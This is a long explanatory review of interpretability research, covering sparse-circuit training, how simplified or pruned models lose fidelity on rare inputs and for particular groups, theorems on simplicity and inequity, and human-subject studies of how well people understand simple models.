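The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's, but that rule fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was correct 81% of the time on same-gender sentences. Of the 77 searches that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that were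 almost always wrong on those sentences.

Drori blames the search method and takes no position on whether sparse training is promising. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao's group set them to their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful, though larger, ones, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". So these failures may be less common in Gao's circuits. The bracket circuit is the least doubtful, since predictions based on it held for the full model.

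A network may not have a single right circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two bits was 1. Many circuits inside it reproduced its answers perfectly, and a single circuit could fit several explanations. Testing predictions on new inputs can rule out some candidates, but several may remain.

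### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. For example, one weight in one of Drori's sparse models mattered mainly around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

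A good rule must cover the positions where the weight matters and exclude the rest. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0002. The rule then recovers 80% of the effect. Its score is the lower of that percentage and 100% minus the percentage recovered by restoring the weight everywhere else. If restoring it everywhere else recovers 20%, both figures are 80%, so the score is 80%. A weight passed if its best rule applied to no more than half of all positions and scored at least 75% on average on new text, reliably enough to rule out luck.

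| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest, since they share a design and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to pass, but about 85% to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that a large fraction of all the weights has an explanation, because zero weights are trivial to interpret. This is true but unhelpful, since it would hold for a model with 99% zeros even if nobody understood the other weights. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

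### Limiting activity instead of connections

Korznikov's group limited how many neurons could be active at once, without restricting the weights. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability, and switching off those 11 reduced it to a fifth. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prediction for one sentence, much less than Gao's string circuit explains. The group also set the neurons outside each circuit to zero, as Drori did, so some of the circuits may be misleading in the same way.

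Their model is useful for testing other methods because its layers really do add up the contributions of a few neurons, which a sparse autoencoder should be able to find. The group trained one on a layer's output and compared the directions it found with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average match was 0.47, compared with 0.71 for a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The autoencoder's score is a reason for caution about studies that use autoencoder features to judge whether pruning made a model more readable.

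### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues found that with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved. The wider model has more possible connections and fewer nonzero weights per neuron.

Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. The group also tested whether nodes could work as simple on-off signals, which would make them easier to explain. Although the results were noisy, this tended to work better with more nonzero weights, so the sparsest model, which had the smallest circuits, did not necessarily have the simplest nodes.

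Korznikov's group measured a similar trade-off in 35 models. With *M* as a measure of width and *K* as the number of neurons that can be active at once, the loss was roughly

1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015.

Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. Matching an ordinary model, which has no limit on activity, took eight times the width. The model with eight active neurons needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match an ordinary one with 1,024.

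Researchers have not settled whether making neurons monosemantic, so that each responds to a single concept, must reduce performance. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which making neurons less monosemantic improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with the model's capacity.

The amount of computing required is a more definite obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, a comparable sparse model would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

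Training sparse networks is inefficient partly because of hardware. Graphics processors multiply numbers in large solid blocks, so scattered zeros save little work. On one common chip, the H100, the units that handle such blocks do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the others. Training also has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which to keep. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao's group believes this kind of model can't become as efficient as a dense one.

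Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their models interpretable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by the standards of those in use, has about 8 billion weights, 100 to 400 times as many as a model with 20 to 80 million. Korznikov's main model has only five layers and about 21 million weights in the parts that hold its neurons. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but think sparse models will probably never match the best ones. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

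### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model could still be useful as a surrogate for a dense model that stays in use. Gao's group tried this by training a sparse model together with bridges, small translators that convert the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's and back at every layer. Ordinary distillation compares only the two models' outputs, but this training also penalises poor translations. It also runs mixed models, with early layers from one model and later layers from the other, and penalises predictions that differ from the dense model's.

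The group tested the bridges by changing one number in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. In a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they set the number that represents the type of quotation mark to its value for a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They also changed a number that represents whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction shifted in the expected direction, but the effect was smaller.

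These results are encouraging, but they cover only two hand-picked numbers in a dense model with four layers. They show that the sparse model's numbers correspond to something that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps, which is what someone reading the sparse circuit would want to know. Building a bridge to a large model would also take a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

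Researchers may be able to find small circuits in dense models without training a sparse one. Zhang cites work by Yan and colleagues, who rewrite a trained model's weights as combinations of sparse parts and find smaller circuits at equal fidelity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons of ordinary language models already give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. If this holds up, researchers could trace circuits in the models people use, though a circuit with few neurons still takes work to understand if each neuron responds to several concepts.

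## Where simplified models go wrong, and for whom

A simplified model is most useful when it helps people predict what the original will do in situations nobody has tried. But researchers usually measure fidelity on cases much like the ones they used to build the simplified model, and they report an average. A good average can hide failures on unfamiliar inputs, rare cases, or one group of people.

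### Faithful only on familiar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested simplified versions of small transformers that complete nested brackets. After "( [ ] { }", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". The training text had 200,000 sequences, 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The network has two layers, each with one attention head. The first layer seems to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

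Friedman's group simplified the second head in three ways:

- They ran 1,000 training sequences through the network, found the directions in which the head's keys and queries varied most, and discarded the other directions.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the attention one-hot, so that the head takes everything from the highest-scoring token instead of averaging over many. This method needs no data.

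They compared each version with the original on bracket patterns from the training text with different types of bracket, on new patterns, and on deeper nesting. The original was perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

The simplified network, with only four dimensions left, gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On new patterns it often gave a different answer, although the original got almost all of them right. A version simplified by clustering had the same weakness. Anyone who relied on either version would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new patterns.

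A model may need a direction along which its keys vary very little. Suppose each key holds two numbers. The first is 3 at odd depths and −3 at even depths, and the second rises from 0.1 at depth 1 to 1.0 at depth 10. If all depths are equally common, the first number accounts for 99% of the variation, so the method would discard the second. The simplified head would still work on text with only two levels, but it couldn't tell depth 1 from depth 3. Friedman and colleagues found something similar in their networks. When the original made a mistake, it often attended two levels too high or too low, and a version with eight dimensions did the same. But the simplified version also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

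One-hot attention matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where the one-hot version was slightly more accurate. Ordinary attention always gives some weight to irrelevant tokens. If the product of query and key is 4 for the right bracket and 0 for 20 other tokens, the right bracket gets 73% of the attention. With 60 other tokens it gets only 48%, and the others may outweigh it. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases, so someone who studied only that version would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

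The group found similar gaps in larger networks, with four layers of four heads each, trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. When the researchers reduced the dimensions of one head at a time, the simplified networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no clear difference, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also helps predict which bracket comes next.

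The gaps were larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and keywords. One attention head seems to copy repeated names by finding an earlier occurrence and using what came next. Simplifying this head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. An ordinary test on Java would have revealed the problem, whereas the four-dimensional bracket network passed the test on familiar inputs almost perfectly.

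Friedman and colleagues think gaps are largest when a task depends on using one feature precisely, and smaller when many nearby clues point to the same answer. They suggest including unfamiliar inputs in the data used to choose the dimensions or clusters. This might sometimes help, but a feature that varies little could still drop out. They tested only small networks and simplified one part at a time, and they think simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps.

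High fidelity on test data therefore doesn't justify predictions about new situations. Even Boix-Adserà's guarantee for distilled trees covers only inputs from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose 1% of a hospital's test patients have a rare condition, and a surrogate disagrees with the network on exactly those patients. Its fidelity is 99%, and would be 100% if the test data included none of them. If an outbreak raises their share to 30%, fidelity falls to 70%, although neither model has changed.

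The hospital can detect the drop by running both models on the new patients, but it can't rely on the surrogate before the outbreak to predict how the network will behave. Researchers used the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model to correctly predict a failure on longer text, but they had to run the full model to confirm it.

### What pruned image networks lose

Student networks often give different answers from their teachers even when their accuracy is the same, and pruned networks can differ from the originals in a similar way. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested whether pruning harms all classes equally. They trained 30 ImageNet networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed by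 more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that among the 30 unpruned ones.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a different usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
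| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The 68 classes at 30% pruning are weak evidence. A class counted if its result had at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would qualify even if pruning affected them all equally. Chance can't explain the figures for heavier pruning. Some classes did better than the average, but the losses were on average much larger than the gains.

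At 90% pruning, overall accuracy fell by only 4.1 percentage points, although the usual answer changed for 10.3% of the images. Those images were already difficult. The unpruned networks got 39.8% of them right, compared with 81.2% of the rest. Hooker and colleagues then had 85 volunteers examine 1,230 images without knowing which ones pruning had affected:

| What volunteers reported | Affected images | Other images |
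|---|---|---|
| Several objects, so that more than one label could be right | 59% | 40% |
| Classes that are hard to tell apart, such as two kinds of crab | 44% | 9% |
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20% | 9% |

Some of the changes are therefore harmless. If a picture shows a canoe and a paddle, it hardly matters which label the network gives it. But confusing two kinds of crab is a real loss, and it would matter even more to a hospital if a network began to confuse two similar diseases.

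The damage also depends on how hard the task is for the network. On CIFAR-10, pruning had an unusual effect on at most two of the ten classes at any level of pruning. Pruning did more harm on distorted ImageNet photographs than on clean ones. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 69% to 64% on photographs with altered brightness, but from 42% to 25% on photographs with one kind of random noise. Hooker's group suggests that networks use much of their spare capacity for unusual inputs. If so, a network can seem to have many unnecessary weights mainly because the test set contains few of the cases that need them.

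### Why the damage is uneven, and attempts to repair it

*Why* some groups lose more is partly a matter of calculus. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) points to differences in the gradient and the Hessian, which measure how steeply each group's loss changes as the weights move and how sharply it curves. If a single weight changes by Δ, a group's loss changes by roughly

*g*Δ + ½*h*Δ²,

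where *g* is the gradient for that group and *h* is the curvature.

Training brings the average gradient over the whole dataset close to zero, but the gradients for separate groups can be nonzero and cancel out. Suppose that for one weight, the gradient is 0.01 for a majority group with 90% of the examples and −0.09 for a minority group with the other 10%. If the weight is 0.2, pruning it changes it by −0.2. Ignoring curvature, the majority's loss falls by 0.002 and the minority's rises by 0.018. The average loss stays the same, so an engineer who checks only the average will think the weight was useless.

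Zhang's restoration test helps locate such losses inside a network. In that test, putting back weights in a class's circuit repaired most of the damage to that class. The 2022 paper also describes a retraining method and reports that it largely removes the differences between groups.

For language models, *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) changes the pruning step itself. SparseGPT is designed to keep the average squared change in each layer's output small, and the new method adds a term based on the differences between paired inputs. This term affects which weights the method removes and how it adjusts the rest. In nine language models, the method improved results on two tests of social bias in question answering without making the models worse at predicting text or at other tasks. The bias tests measure whether a model relies on stereotypes, not whether it is equally accurate for everyone who uses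 it.

*Less Is More?* (2025) found that, in summaries of political tweets and product reviews, the choice of pruning method affected fairness more than the choice of sample text used to decide which weights to remove.

### Speakers and languages that lose more

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, measured how shortening a speech recogniser affects its accuracy for different groups. They removed layers two at a time from the part that processes sound, retrained the component that connects that part to a language model, and tested each version on 26,417 recordings. The table shows word error rates, roughly the number of errors per 100 words, for everyone and for the two groups they compared throughout.

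| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 |

Removing two layers improved the overall result but made it worse for Black speakers, for whom the error rate was already highest. An engineer who looked only at the overall figure would have chosen the shorter model. The change for Black speakers is 0.9 points, though, and the researchers trained each version only once. Their statistical test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for variation between training runs.

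Removing eight layers widened the gap in error rate between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points. Black speakers had about twice the error rate of Asian speakers before pruning and 1.9 times afterwards, so most of the widening is what we'd expect if pruning multiplied everyone's errors by the same factor. Even so, pruning added 24 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 13 for Asian speakers. The gap between men and women is harder to explain by a common factor, because it more than tripled, from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with men worse off.

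The overall error rate sometimes makes the damage obvious. In two smaller recognisers, removing the first two layers raised it by 2.3 and 10.8 points. On another collection of recordings, in English, Danish and Dutch, differences between accents remained but did not clearly widen. Light finetuning of the large recogniser lowered the error rate for every group, but more for the groups that were already doing well.

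Accuracy losses can differ even more between languages. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, a language model, and tested it on factual questions in nine languages. When the model generated its own answers, its accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

Multiple-choice tests missed much of the loss. Averaged across the languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% on written answers, but only from 90.0% to 86.8% on multiple-choice questions. Among questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, in Swahili the pruned model could answer 39% only as multiple-choice questions, compared with 12% in English.

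The pruned model usually still had the right answer among its likely options, with the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth. Putting one worked example in the prompt reduced the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points. Some of the errors may also come from strict marking. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century", which Wen and colleagues count as wrong, although it is only less precise. Smaller versions of Qwen more often lost the ability to recognise the right answer at all.

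### A smaller tree that misses rare attacks

Decision trees have the same problem when some classes are rare. Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, trained trees to identify attacks in network traffic. Their method groups similar kinds of traffic and gives each group its own tree. The trees were often far too large to read, with hundreds of thousands of nodes, so the researchers used a program that merges them into one tree and shrinks it while trying to preserve accuracy.

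On one dataset, this made the tree up to 4,500 times smaller, leaving 177 nodes, with no loss of accuracy. But the F1 score dropped because the program had pruned away rare kinds of attack. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The dataset has 15 classes of traffic, and six of the attack classes each make up at most 1% of the data. Suppose one attack accounts for 0.1% of the traffic and the tree detects it with an F1 score of 0.8. If pruning removes every leaf for that attack, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The average F1 over the 15 classes falls by about 0.8/15, or 0.053, which is much easier to notice.

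CART's pruning rule would do the same. With a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, it removes any leaf that prevents errors on less than 0.1% of cases, whether those cases are harmless downloads or break-ins. On another dataset in the study, a program that labelled everything harmless would be over 95% accurate.

Results on other data support this explanation. On a dataset with 20 equally common classes, the researchers cut the tree to 122 nodes, 293 times smaller, without losing accuracy or F1. On a dataset where several attacks were rare, even a fourfold cut lowered F1 slightly. The datasets differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the pruning program should preserve F1 or penalize missed attacks more than false alarms.

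Fidelity is also an average, so a surrogate that matches the original model on 98% of applicants can still hide unfair treatment if most of the other 2% belong to one group.

### When a simpler score is less efficient and less fair

Pruning methods could improve, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that one common kind of simplification has a drawback however well people carry it out. They consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants by a score and admits as many as there are places. An applicant's true productivity, meaning whatever the decision-maker is selecting for, depends only on the applicant's features, but members of a disadvantaged group less often have the features that go with high productivity. Efficiency is the average productivity of those admitted, and equity is the share of them from the disadvantaged group.

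A simple score checks some features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone with the same checked features their average productivity. A decision tree works this way, since each leaf combines people who differ in features that the tree didn't test on their path. Suppose a college has 200 applicants, half of them from each group:

| Grades | Essay | Productivity | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
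|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Good | Weak | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Poor | Strong | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor | Weak | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The college has 60 places and ignores the essays to keep things simple. It randomly picks 60 of the 120 applicants with good grades. Their average productivity is 75, and 20 of them are expected to come from the disadvantaged group.

The first theorem is that for every simple score there is a more complex one that is no worse on efficiency or equity for any number of places, and better on both for some number. Here the college could admit the 20 disadvantaged applicants with good grades and strong essays, then fill the other 40 places at random from the remaining 100 applicants with good grades. Those 100 have an average productivity of 70, and 20 of them are disadvantaged. The average productivity of everyone admitted rises to (20 × 100 +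 40 × 70)/60 = 80, and the expected number of disadvantaged students rises to 28.

The second theorem concerns scores that ignore group membership and lump together people of different productivity. Splitting each set of people by group makes such a score more efficient and less equitable. Among applicants with good grades, average productivity is 77.5 for advantaged applicants and 70 for disadvantaged ones. A college that cared only about productivity and didn't read the essays would therefore give all 60 places to advantaged applicants. If it read the essays, it would have no such reason to use group membership, because two applicants with the same grades and essays are equally productive.

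| How the college chooses | Average productivity | Disadvantaged students among 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 75 | 20 |
| Strong disadvantaged applicants first, then grades | 80 | 28 |
| Grades and group | 77.5 | 0 |
| Grades and essays for everyone | 100 | 17 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr as a possible real case of the second theorem. When local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records, the racial gap in callback rates grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the records relied more on race.

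The last row of the table shows why we shouldn't read too much into the first theorem. Reading everyone's essays produces the most productive class but admits fewer disadvantaged students than using grades alone. The rule that improves both measures treats the groups differently, which the law may forbid if the groups are defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that many institutions already consider other kinds of disadvantage, such as where an applicant grew up.

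The theorems also make the strong assumption that, of any two combinations of features, the one with higher productivity has the higher ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people. The ratios in the example (2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25) satisfy this assumption, but real data may not. The proofs also assume that there are no coincidental ties between averages, which matters less because tiny changes to the numbers would remove them.

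The theorems assume that the exact average is known for every set of people. A college with few past applicants might estimate the value of a strong essay so badly that grades alone would work better. The first theorem also doesn't guarantee that the improvement is large enough to justify a more complicated rule. Additive models fall outside this definition of simplicity because they don't average over people who share a few features.

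The theorems' most important assumption for fairness is that a feature means the same thing in both groups. If the college's readers give disadvantaged applicants lower marks for equally good essays, two applicants with the same recorded features are not equally productive. The theorems then don't apply, and leaving out the essay might make admissions fairer.

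## Experiments on whether people understand simpler models better

A model that fails on rare cases does less harm if the people who use it notice the failures. Advocates of simple models expect simplicity to help people notice them, because people can understand a simple model. Understanding a model could mean predicting its output, relying on it as much as is warranted, noticing when it is badly wrong, or making better decisions with it. People can have one of these abilities without the others. A loan officer might know exactly how a scorecard will rate an applicant and still not notice that someone typed an extra zero in the applicant's income.

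### Same predictions, different presentation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested all four abilities on the same task. They ran four randomised experiments with a total of 3,800 people in the United States, whom they recruited online, and they registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model's predictions to help them. The simpler version of the model was

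price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000,

so it values an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet at $840,000. The other version added six features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, which made four groups in all.

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two versions gave the same prediction for all but one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore come from how the model looked rather than how well it predicted.

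The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. Those with a model did the following:

1. For practice, they estimated the prices of ten apartments with the model's prediction in view, and then saw the actual prices.
2. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict.
3. They saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. Both versions add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions for these apartments were far too high. A second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, closer to what most Americans pay.

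### Working out what the model will predict

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. Based on the published test statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups in the first experiment and 1.0 lower in the second, a large effect. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Showing people how a model works can therefore help them predict its output if the model is small enough for them to use, but can make their guesses worse if it is too large.

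The type of model matters too. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, each with two to five input features. Participants worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then for a slightly different one. They followed the tree on a diagram but had to work through the other two models on arithmetic worksheets. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried.

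| Model | First input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The tree did best by a clear margin, but its 77% probably includes some lucky guesses. If people either knew the answer or guessed between two options at random, only 54% of them could follow the tree on the first input, compared with 27% for the regression and 20% for the network. On the changed input, people did no better than chance with the network, although some had spent more than half an hour working through it.

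These results support the usual ranking of the three types of model, but they don't fully separate a model's type from its size. The largest networks needed more operations than any other model, and Slack and colleagues say they can't tell whether people failed because of the number of operations or because of something else about networks.

Decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and give the answer for each, can be easier to use than trees. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared tables, trees and rules using business students who had never used any of these formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Judged on speed, accuracy and confidence, they did best with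 tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. But Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred trees to tables for games, so the best format may depend on the task.

### Which trees slow people down

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, varied the properties of trees that classify animals. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people took part, all of them data-mining experts, students of informatics or other IT specialists, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

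| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
| Say which attributes would have to change to put the animal in another class | 87.7% |
| Find what is unusual about a few members of a class, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% |

Having to read further down the tree to answer a question slowed people down the most. When they classified animals, reading deeper made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the questions seem harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but not if the answer was near the top. Accuracy tended to fall with depth in the three harder tasks, though the drop was not statistically significant.

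Across 11 trees, people's average difficulty rating for a whole tree correlated much more strongly with its number of leaves (0.97) than with its depth (0.57). These results support judging the hypertension tree by the length of its paths if it is meant for a nurse, and by its number of leaves if it is meant for an auditor.

The correlation of 0.97 may not hold for larger trees, and averages can hide disagreement. Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare a tree that splits two ways at each test with a shallower tree that splits three ways. Most people clearly preferred one or the other, but they were divided about equally, so the average showed almost no preference.

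Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.9. They preferred a drawn tree to a plain-text version by 2.3, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.5. Leaf count doesn't measure the effect of names, because a tree has the same number of leaves whether its first test is "has feathers" or "attribute 7".

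Experience made the biggest difference on the hardest task, where data-mining experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students found it 64% of the time. Results from one group may therefore not apply to the other.

### Shorter rules can take longer to read

Analysts can shorten a set of rules by defining a concept once and then using its name. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether this helps in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote rules about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants predicted the recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was correct, or decided whether a change in the circumstances would alter its correctness.

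Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded the rest, nearly all for failing the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
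| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Defining concepts by name instead of spelling them out each time | 7.9 | 13.0 |

The effects of new concepts are statistically clear in both settings, while the effects of length are clear in only one. The figures for repetition could easily be chance. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) similarly reports that new concepts and extra lines slowed people down much more than repeated terms did.

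Naming a concept makes the rules that use it shorter, but readers then have to look up the definition. Lage's group expected names to save time, and suggests that the names might have made the rules harder to scan. People who use the same rules every day might learn the definitions and lose less time, but this experiment couldn't show that because each question involved a different alien.

This finding raises doubts about methods that shrink a tree by using more complex tests, such as a weighted sum of features or a curve. The experiment didn't include such tests, but Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska that found a preference for trees without weighted-sum tests.

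No kind of added complexity significantly affected accuracy in Lage's experiments. This may be because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer instead of making mistakes. The researchers also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which could hide effects on those who find such rules difficult. Accuracy depended much more on the type of question. In the experiment on length, the fitted results imply that a person who got 90% of the prediction questions right would get only about 62% to 69% right when asked what a change would do.

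In Slack's study, by contrast, people made more mistakes with trees that required more operations. A path with five tests takes 17 operations by that count, and a path with ten takes 32. With regressions and networks, people took longer when there were more operations but did not clearly make more mistakes. Slack and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lage's group in which the best proxy for how easily people could use a tree varied by dataset. Possible proxies included the number of nodes and the average path length.

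Counting tests or leaves is therefore a reasonable way to predict which of two similar trees will take longer to use. These counts predict mistakes less reliably, and they don't allow a fair comparison between a tree, a table and a formula.

### Relying on the model when it deserves it

On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them, so people who judged the model well should have stayed close to it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's group expected people to follow the two-feature model with a visible formula more closely than the eight-feature model with a hidden one, but found no significant difference in either of the first two experiments. The data from the first experiment make a difference of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation unlikely.

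People's stated confidence in the model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who used the eight-feature version with its formula hidden, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

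A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured trust in another way. Participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The measure was

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the two versions did not differ significantly. Calling the eight-feature model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

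The two versions in the main comparison differ both in the number of features and in whether the formula is visible, so two opposite effects could cancel out. Across all four versions of the third experiment, seeing the formula affected the weight of advice (p = 0.001), apparently by increasing it. In the first experiment, though, people deviated most from the eight-feature model whose formula they could see. Showing the formula may therefore influence how much people rely on a model, but not in a consistent direction.

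More trust isn't always better. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance. Short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. People's preferences are limited evidence for the same reason. Lumadjeng and colleagues found that finance professionals and AI researchers preferred different rules, but this doesn't show when either group would be right to rely on the rule it preferred.

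### Noticing a bad prediction

The apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet was invented for the experiment. The two-feature formula values it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. People who saw a formula gave estimates closer to this inflated prediction than people who saw none, although seeing a formula might be expected to make the problem easier to notice.

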